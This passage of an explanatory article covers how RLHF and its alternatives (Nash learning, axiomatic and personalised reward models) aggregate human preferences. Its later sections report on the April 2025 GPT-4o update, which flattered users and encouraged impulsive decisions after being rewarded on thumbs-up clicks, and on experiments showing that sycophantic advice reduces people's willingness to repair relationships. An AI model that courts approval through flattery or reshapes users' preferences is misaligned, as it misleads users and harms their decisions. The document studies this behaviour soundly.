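| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An opponent that varies its answers gets an average of these rows, which is also one half.

When group 1 grows to 36 per cent, the equilibrium changes only slightly, to 36 per cent A, 28 per cent B and 36 per cent C. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning reflects the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF, which can switch from one answer to another after a tiny change in the population. But C's share rises here even though the group that grew ranks C last, so the mixture does not simply follow the groups' sizes.

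If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the equilibrium consists of that answer alone. In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, Nash learning would choose A, even though B won the Borda count. Adding or removing a worse version of B would not change this choice, because 60 per cent of evaluators prefer A to B whatever else is on the list.

### The Nash-MD algorithm

Like RLHF, Nash learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches it by repeating four steps. (MD stands for mirror descent, a method of optimisation.)

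1. The current policy writes an answer, y.
2. An opponent writes another answer, y′. The opponent is a blend of the current and starting policies, and a number β sets the starting policy's share.
3. The preference model estimates the chance that people prefer y to y′.
4. The algorithm makes y more probable if this chance exceeds one half by more than the penalty, and less probable if it falls short.

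For a neural network with parameters θ, the update is proportional to

$$\nabla_{\theta} \ln \pi(y)\left[P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]$$

where μ is the starting policy. To form the opponent, the algorithm raises the current policy's probabilities to the power 1 − β and the starting policy's to the power β, multiplies them and rescales the results. For example, if there are two possible answers and the current policy gives one of them 90 per cent of the time, while the starting policy gives it 50 per cent of the time, an opponent with β = 0.125 gives it 87 per cent of the time.

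With β = 0, the policy plays against itself and may go round the cycle from A to C to B and back to A. With β = 1, it learns only to beat the starting policy. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD settles at the equilibrium if the policy is a table with one probability for each answer, but the proof does not cover neural networks. Halving τ quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee.

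### Results on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested the method by training language models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted a preference model and a reward model to the same 92,820 training comparisons, then trained policies on each. A larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the summaries in place of human raters. Each comparison of two policies used 2,000 samples, which gave a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

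| β | Opponent during training | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Current policy | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | Blend | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | Blend | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | Blend | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | Blend | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | Blend | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | Blend | 28.4% |
| 1 | Starting policy | 14.8% |

The RLHF policy was a strong baseline, beating the starting policy 99 per cent of the time. Playing against a blend that was mostly the current policy worked best. However, the drop at β = 0.25 is too large to be sampling error, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results.

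The researchers say they wanted to show how to implement Nash learning, not to prove it superior. The preference model predicted human choices slightly better than the reward model did, at about 78 per cent compared with 76, which may account for part of the 59.8 per cent win rate. The two methods also used different penalties. The researchers did not test whether the human comparisons contained cycles, so their results cannot show that handling cycles raised the win rate.

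### Arrow's theorem

Economists and political theorists have studied cycles for decades as part of social choice theory, which examines how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Its most famous result, published by Kenneth Arrow in 1951, concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings into one group ranking. With three or more options and a finite group of at least two voters, no rule meets all of these conditions:

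- It produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
- Its order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting on each pair fails only the first condition, because it can produce a cycle. Bradley-Terry fitting always produces a ranking, but it fails the third condition because adding a worse version of B moved B above A in the earlier example.

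Arrow's theorem does not transfer directly to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ballot from every voter. In RLHF, the number of possible answers is unlimited, and each evaluator sees only a few. The reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. Nash learning is further from Arrow's setting because it produces the probability of giving each answer rather than a ranking.

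Dai and Fleisig argue that training a reward model involves two problems: predicting preferences about new answers and combining the preferences of people who disagree. Researchers have concentrated almost entirely on prediction. To help with combining preferences, Dai and Fleisig adapt several voting conditions, or axioms, to cover scores and unseen answers.

Condorcet consistency normally requires a rule to choose an option that beats every other by majority vote, but Dai and Fleisig's adaptation compares the average strength of people's preferences instead. In the Pell Grant example, the majority favoured leaving the grant information out, while including it gave the greater average benefit, so the two versions would require different answers.

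### Axioms that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two conditions that seem easier to meet than Arrow's full list. Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank one answer above another if every evaluator does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if the reward model can produce such a ranking.

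They proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can fail both requirements if the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose a reward model scores four messages using only their brevity and warmth. Eighty per cent of evaluators give brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 2, and the other 20 per cent give them weights of −2 and 1.

| Message | Brevity | Warmth | Value to the 80 per cent | Value to the 20 per cent |
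|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y. But if evaluators always choose the message they value more, and developers compare every pair equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.73 for brevity and 0.34 for warmth, so Z scores slightly below Y.

This happens because the choices record which message people prefer, but not by how much. W and X differ only in brevity, and 80 per cent of evaluators choose W, so the fit gives brevity a substantial weight. W is both briefer and warmer than Y, but the share choosing W is still 80 per cent, so the fit gives warmth little weight. Weights of 1 for brevity and 2 for warmth would reproduce the majority's ranking of W, X, Z, Y, so the fit fails both axioms.

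Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of fitting methods, but it shows only that they can fail. In this example, Z scores just 0.004 below Y, too little to matter much in training. Developers also usually train a reward model's whole network, so its features are not fixed. As the Borda result implies, a model that can give any answer any score satisfies Pareto optimality.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that satisfies both axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), by Dong, Yu and Poupart, shows that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can also satisfy them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on synthetic and real data, including data with cycles. None of these methods removes a cycle, since a reward function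 still has to rank the answers.

### Answers that the model cannot tell apart

Social choice theorists usually take the list of options as given. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that a reward model effectively determines the list of options itself. It turns each answer into a set of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes the reward from those numbers, so two answers with the same representation must get the same reward.

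In the example of the three equal groups, suppose the model cannot distinguish the short message (A) from the checklist (C) and treats them as one kind of answer. People prefer A to B two times in three and C to B one time in three, so this combined kind appears to beat B half the time, and the model no longer captures the cycle.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. Agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can match, even after the model has merged the answers it cannot distinguish. A more detailed representation reduces embedding loss but can reveal more cycles, which increases agreement cost. In this example, merging A and C shifts error from agreement cost to embedding loss without changing the total, because the model predicts a 50/50 split for every pair either way.

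The same pattern appeared in synthetic data and in real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. As representations became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

With unlimited data and the best possible fit, extra detail could not increase total error, because the model would not have to use it. A rise in error at higher levels of detail must therefore come from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the rewards, so this last result probably does not mean that cycles make detailed representations harmful.

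A high agreement cost does not prove that there are cycles either. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of evaluators always preferred the shorter of two messages. Bradley-Terry scores could not match every split, but the majorities still formed a clear ranking.

### How common cycles may be

One objection to Nash learning is that cycles may be too rare to justify it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle if people differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each person likes answers less the further they are from her ideal length. Cycles require more complicated disagreements, such as the three groups' different priorities in the flatmate example.

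In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that with three or more evaluators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This seems to point to the opposite conclusion, but the theorem assumes that evaluators draw their rankings at random, with some answers more likely to rank highly than others, and does not measure real preferences.

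If three evaluators each rank three answers at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent. Ten answers contain 120 different sets of three, so on average between six and seven sets form cycles. At least one cycle can therefore be likely even if most sets of three have a clear order. Cycles in this model also depend on having few evaluators. In a large enough population, majority preferences would follow the answers' underlying chances of ranking highly, and a reward function could represent them.

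Munos and colleagues compared 14 trained models in pairs, which gives a little evidence about whether preferences form cycles. One model beat all 13 others, and the only cycles involved win rates of 51.2 per cent or less, which are within the margin of error. But the win rates were averages over many posts, so they could hide cycles between individual summaries. They also came from a language model's judgements, so they do not measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

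Dong and colleagues mention another defence of RLHF, a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF agrees with the majority if only one evaluator labels each comparison. This condition is common in practice, but the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, so agreement with the recorded choices does not show that the policy follows what most people want.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that Nash learning ends up close to RLHF with a suitable reward if the part of people's preferences that no reward can express is small enough relative to the penalty. A small cycle in those preferences could therefore still matter if the penalty is weak.

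Their own method starts with an answer and randomly replaces it with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. Repeating this gives a stable set of probabilities for the answers. When the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, the first round is almost the same as RLHF, and the second adds most of the correction for cycles. If this holds for large language models, developers could get most of the benefit from two rounds of training.

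Koriyama and Liang also call Nash learning pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for a worst-case opponent. Other researchers have changed the game, for example by letting one policy move first or by adding players. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies risk-sensitive players.

### One policy for every user

Nash learning still pools evaluators' preferences, since the preference model receives no information about who the evaluators are. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so in the Pell Grant example the equilibrium without a penalty never includes the grant information, however much some students need it.

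Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because it may produce several answers. They prove that, without a penalty or ties, this happens only if no answer beats all the others by majority vote. If evaluators split 60/40 between two answers, the policy therefore always gives the majority's answer. A penalty keeps some variety, but with τ = 0.008, as in the summary experiment, and equal starting probabilities, the policy would still give the majority's answer almost every time.

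When the policy does mix its answers, it picks one at random, regardless of which answer the user prefers. In the cycle with three equal groups, every user has a one-in-three chance of getting her favourite answer and the same chance of getting her least favourite. If she asks again, she may get different advice, even though her situation and preferences haven't changed. If developers knew which group she belonged to, they could give her the answer she prefers every time.

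## Shared features with personal weights: reward models for different evaluators

If developers know who made each judgement, they can fit a separate reward model for each group of evaluators. But each model then learns only from its own group's judgements, and a small group may supply very few. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) proposed a compromise for cases where people recognise the same qualities in an answer but care about them to different degrees. Its reward model uses everyone's judgements to learn the qualities, and each group's judgements to learn how much that group values them.

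### One representation, different weights

The reward that group u gives to answer y after prompt x is

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} M\, w_u$$

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers that an existing language model computes from the prompt and answer. The matrix M, which all groups share, turns this list into a few features, such as brevity and warmth. Each group u has its own weights w_u, which cannot be negative and add up to 1.

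Suppose everyone agrees that a short message to the flatmate (A) has a brevity of 4 and a warmth of 1, and that a longer one (B) has a brevity of 1 and a warmth of 3.

| Group | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Reward for A | Reward for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80% of evaluators) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 88% |
| Minority (20% of evaluators) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 27% |

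Sharing features can greatly reduce how much a model has to learn from a small group's judgements. If φ contains 1,000 numbers and the minority has made 100 comparisons, a separate reward model would have to estimate 1,000 weights from those 100 comparisons. If a shared model has already learned to recognise brevity and warmth from the whole dataset, it only has to learn from the minority's comparisons how that group divides its weight between the two.

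### Max-min training

Even with a reward for each group, developers still have to decide what a single policy should do. Mukherjee and colleagues took their answer from MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group gets the least:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{u} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \tau D(\pi, \mu) \right\}$$

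Here E_π[r_u] is group u's average reward under policy π, and τD is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy μ.

In the example, suppose there is no penalty and the policy gives A with probability p. The majority's average reward is 1.4 + 2p and the minority's is 2.6 − p. The max-min policy maximises the lower of the two, so it sets p to 0.4, where both groups get 2.2. A policy that maximised the average across all evaluators would always give A. The max-min policy does not depend on the size of the groups, so a minority of 1 per cent would have as much influence as one of 20 per cent.

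In practice, a very small minority benefits less. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group, and the bound on each model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplied. A group that supplied 1 per cent of the data has an error bound about ten times as large as the whole dataset would give. The policy is then trained to satisfy the minority using a poor estimate of that group's preferences.

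Mukherjee and colleagues showed this by repeating one of the method's original experiments, in which a simulated majority prefers positive film reviews and a simulated minority prefers concise ones. The minority did about as well as the majority only when it supplied roughly 20 per cent of the data. That threshold comes from one small task, and because the error depends on the number of comparisons, 1 per cent of a very large dataset might be enough.

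### Results with simulated groups

Mukherjee and colleagues then compared max-min training with and without shared features. For film reviews, they simulated a majority that wanted brevity and a minority that weighted positivity at 70 per cent and brevity at 30 per cent. For school maths problems, both groups weighted correctness at 20 per cent, but otherwise the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score.

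| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

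Shared features helped for reviews whatever the minority's share, but for maths only when that share was 10 per cent or less. With separate models, the maths score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1 to 5 per cent. More data should not lower the score, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the gaps.

The formula alone cannot explain the gains either. The reward model had two shared features for reviews and 16 for maths, and each task had two groups, so each group could have put all its weight on a different feature. That would amount to two separate reward models. Any real advantage must therefore come from how the network trains.

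A third experiment used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The simulated majority mostly valued harmlessness, and the minority valued only helpfulness. With a minority of 1 per cent, shared features raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, each with a reported uncertainty of 0.024. The majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Because the majority was already the worse-off group, the result got worse by the max-min standard.

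### Unknown types and new people

These experiments gave the reward model each evaluator's group. A mixture model instead infers group membership from evaluators' choices. Fitting starts with a guess at each group's reward function, then alternates between estimating how likely each evaluator is to belong to each group and refitting the reward functions using those probabilities.

In the flatmate example, someone who chooses B once has about a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the minority. If she makes the same kind of choice on three similar pairs, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Chidambaram and colleagues' simulations recovered only part of the difference between types this way. Some kinds of comparison data cannot identify the types at all.

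A mixture still needs retraining when a new type of person appears. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a network to read a few of a new person's choices and predict the next one without changing its parameters. In the simplest version, the network averages the feature differences between the person's chosen and rejected answers, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to estimate the person's weights.

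They prove that this version can fail even with unlimited examples, because people with stronger preferences almost always choose the same way. Suppose two answers differ by one unit of brevity, and each choice scores +1 for the shorter answer or −1 for the longer. Someone whose weight on brevity is 1 has an average score of 0.46, and someone whose weight is 4 averages 0.96. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person but about 2.1 instead of 4 for the second.

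Response times can correct this, if people decide more quickly when their preference is stronger. In a standard model of decision-making, half the average choice divided by the average response time equals the difference in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time}]}$$

For the person with a weight of 4, the average time in the model's units is 0.12, and half of 0.96/0.12 is 4.

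Sun and colleagues' proof that adaptation from comparisons alone is impossible covers only a network with one simplified layer, although they describe the impossibility as fundamental. A more flexible network could learn to map an average of 0.96 to a weight of 4.

They also tested the method on real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. Participants knew they would get one item, picked at random, from the pair they chose. With 16 examples from a new group of people, a small language model predicted 63.1 per cent of choices without response times and 70.5 per cent with them. The features were each participant's own ratings of the foods, which already accounted for differences in taste. They did not compare these results with those of a single model for everyone, so the results do not show how much adapting to each person helped.

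### How much personal parameters add

Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, made that comparison with real evaluators. They used judgements of Reddit post summaries from the ten evaluators who had made the most comparisons, 23,292 in total.

Li and colleagues' reward model gives each evaluator a personal vector, the sum of a shared vector and an individual adjustment, and places this vector before the text as if it were an extra word. One version is trained using only the personal vectors, while in another, half of the training loss comes from predicting the same choices with the shared vector alone. They also tried building each evaluator's vector from five common ones, which resembles a mixture of types.

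| Reward model | Accuracy for the ten evaluators | Accuracy for other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Personal vectors only | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Personal and shared vectors | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| Five common vectors only | 58.79% | 59.94% |
| Five common vectors and a shared vector | 59.66% | 59.90% |

The best personal model beat the single model by 1.45 percentage points for the ten evaluators. With 4,921 test comparisons, each of those accuracies has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The model also gained 1.45 points for people it had never seen, for whom it used only the shared vector. Information about who was judging cannot explain this second gain, so the improvement may come more from the changes in training than from the personal parameters. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a policy directly, with gains of 0.85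 points for the ten evaluators and 0.98 for others.

If evaluators had weighted the qualities of a summary very differently, about 2,300 comparisons per person should have been enough to reveal some of the difference. The result suggests that most of what this model could predict was shared across evaluators. But the model was only about 60 per cent accurate, so a better one might find personal differences that it missed. The two summaries in each pair also came from similar models, so they may have differed little in ways that people disagree about.

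The gain from personal parameters probably depends on the task, since adapting models to individuals did improve predictions of the harm ratings in PluriHarms.

### One policy for everyone

Personal rewards are less useful when a system cannot tell who is asking, or when everyone should get the same answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine the rewards in such cases in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the personal rewards can rank answers in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the evaluators' choices. They favour the average across users, since counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

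This rules out max-min, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 1 to both of the majority's rewards in the flatmate example changes none of the predicted choices, but it raises the majority's apparent satisfaction, and the max-min policy then gives A about 7 per cent of the time instead of 40. The average reward for A, however, stays 1.4 points above the average for B.

In the conference version of *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. They say that their linear formula restricts the rewards enough to make groups comparable. This makes the groups comparable by assumption and does not measure which group is worse off.

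The Bradley-Terry model infers larger reward gaps for people who choose more consistently, so a decisive evaluator counts for more in the average than a hesitant one, even if both care equally. Shirali and colleagues also recognise that how to combine rewards is a social question, and that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Anonymous comparisons cannot determine the average, as the earlier 50/50 splits showed. In the flatmate example, 76 per cent of all evaluators choose A, and fitting one Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives a gap of 1.14, while the average gap is 1.4.

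Developers can get closer if they know which judgements came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use the approximation

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar{\Delta}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar{\Delta})\,V$$

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, σ″ is its second derivative, Δ̄ is the average reward gap and V is the variance of the gap across evaluators. With an average gap of 1.4 and a variance of 1.44, the formula predicts that 73 per cent choose A. Ignoring the variance gives 80 per cent, which is further from the true figure of 76 per cent.

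Linked judgements reveal how much evaluators vary because people agree with themselves more often than with others. In the example, one person asked twice would choose A both times with a probability of 64 per cent, while two people picked at random would both choose it with a probability of 58 per cent. The bigger this difference, the more evaluators vary.

This correction is only approximate. To find the best policy exactly, Shirali and colleagues consider having one member of every type judge each pair. Suppose the two groups are now the same size, so the average gap is 0.5. The two members both choose A 23.7 per cent of the time and both choose B 8.7 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these percentages is 1, and dividing by 2, the number of types, gives the correct gap of 0.5.

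But this method discards the 68 per cent of pairs on which the two disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent direct training method of this general form must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A consistent method is one that finds the best policy given unlimited data. If ten types chose at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512.

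The conflict applies to methods such as DPO that train a policy without a reward model. Developers can avoid it by fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data, but it requires enough judgements from each type, as well as more compute for training and more storage. Sharing features between types could reduce the number of judgements needed and the extra compute and storage.

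Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using three simulated types that preferred short, medium or long text. Compared with anonymous data, the method raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models, and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for policies trained directly. For each pair, they drew new simulated judgements until all three types agreed, which would be expensive to do with people.

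### Personal or pooled preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. A user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If 60 per cent of people hold the majority view on each of these and the three are unrelated, an assistant that always follows the majority would completely suit only about 22 per cent of its users.

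Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses, but this is true only if the system estimates each person's preferences well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with only personal vectors was less accurate than the single model, even though each evaluator supplied far more comparisons than most users would. Shared features and a shared vector for new users reduce the problem, but a user who has given no feedback still gets the pooled standard.

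Some standards should not vary between users. One person may want a shorter answer about ending a lease and another a warmer one, but the notice period is the same for both. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which keeps universal safety limits and allows individual variation within them. In the shared-feature model, developers could fix the weights on accuracy and safety for everyone and let the weights on brevity and warmth vary. They would still have to decide which weights to fix, and people may disagree about that too.

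Personal rewards could also encourage flattery. Suppose a user wants to move out without giving notice, and prefers an answer saying her flatmate won't mind. A reward model fitted to her choices would learn to favour reassurance, whether or not it was true. Pooled judgements offer some protection if other evaluators, with no stake in the decision, prefer a franker answer. Gârbacea considers the risk of manipulation manageable within limits, but developers would need a way to detect it, and preference data don't show whether a user chose an answer because it was flattering or because it was shorter.

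## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user reactions as a reward

An assistant can learn to flatter all its users if their approval is part of its reward. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and it started removing the update four days later. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

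### The update and the rollback

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts, the fuller of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, it combined several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so users who clicked them became evaluators. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

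The earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of training. What was new may therefore have been using that data as a separate reward signal.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks.

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
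- In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

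OpenAI was less certain about the cause, but believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To test these explanations, researchers would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

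### What a thumbs-up records

Suppose the user who wants to move out without giving notice gets the reassurance she hoped for and clicks thumbs-up. Two weeks later, her flatmate is furious and wants a month's rent, but the recorded thumbs-up stays the same. Like the ratings of the virtual dog, it may also depend on what she has come to expect from the assistant.

Users who click may also differ from those who don't. In the following invented example, 1,000 users see each answer, and those with stronger feelings are more likely to click.

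| Answer | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-down | Approval among reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 800 | 8 (1% react) | 200 | 20 (10% react) | 29% |
| Reassuring | 700 | 35 (5% react) | 300 | 6 (2% react) | 85% |

More users are satisfied with the frank answer, but a reward based on the recorded reactions would favour the reassuring one.

Other reward signals can counteract this, but the outcome may be sensitive to how the signals are weighted. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher and the thumbs signal scores the reassuring answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.7 for the main signal and 0.3 for the thumbs signal, the frank answer leads by 0.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If both answers start out equally likely and the penalty strength is τ = 0.1, this change reduces the frank answer's share from 73 to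 12 per cent. A modest change in the weights could therefore change behaviour a lot, which fits OpenAI's explanation but does not confirm it.

Paid evaluators can also favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training models to score well on preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

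*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that researchers often cannot tell whether an increase in sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. It proposes a constraint that prevents training from making the model agree with users more than it did before. Among the policies that satisfy this constraint, the method chooses the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. This could stop training from adding to sycophancy, but would not remove any that the model already had.

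### Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often models endorse users' actions and how people respond. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 per cent higher, which appears to mean percentage points. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

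The Reddit figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would side with the writer half the time. A model that favours whoever is asking should also side with the other person when that person tells the story. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a separate 2025 study that found models validating both sides of moral conflicts, depending on whose perspective they received.

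In a third test, the models endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents. This counts only answers that explicitly took a side. The median model took a side on 1,432 of 6,560 statements, so 47 per cent of those would be about 10 per cent of the full set. According to the preprint, other ways of counting still showed models endorsing actions much more often than people did. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models.

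Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had blamed in one of four disputes. They read a reply that either supported that person's actions or agreed with the Reddit verdict. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

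The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after the supportive reply than after the critical one. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, varied style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varied source (801 people) | Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
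| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received a supportive one. Participants who thought an AI system had written the reply trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. According to the preprint, people described the supportive and critical systems as objective about equally often. Users may therefore fail to recognise flattery, and if so, asking them to rate an answer's objectivity would not help much.

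The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked unfair criticism more than they liked flattery. The researchers also had no independent verdict on the real conflicts discussed in these chats, so the critical chatbot may sometimes have been wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people prefer flattery to accuracy, if the Reddit verdicts were right. All three experiments measured reactions shortly after one exchange, not whether people later repaired their relationships.

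The preference for support was fairly weak. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, someone from the supportive group would give a higher rating than someone from the critical group about 59 per cent of the time. But as with the earlier 60/40 split, training on this preference with a weak penalty could produce a policy that gives the supportive answer almost every time.

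### Preferences that a system can change

In these experiments, the reply affected both how people saw their own behaviour and how they rated the reply. A system may therefore change the standard by which people judge it, a problem that better sampling of users would not solve. A preference that the system has influenced may last and affect everything the person asks for later, unlike a preference constructed to answer one question.

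Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has situations, actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. They add a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes everything about a person that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

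In one of their examples, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. If he sees them once, he becomes a believer and values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for one period, his original preferences return.

The table compares two policies over two periods.

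| Policy | Initial preferences judge both periods | Believer's preferences judge both periods | Bob's preferences at the time judge each period | The preferences he ends up with judge both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
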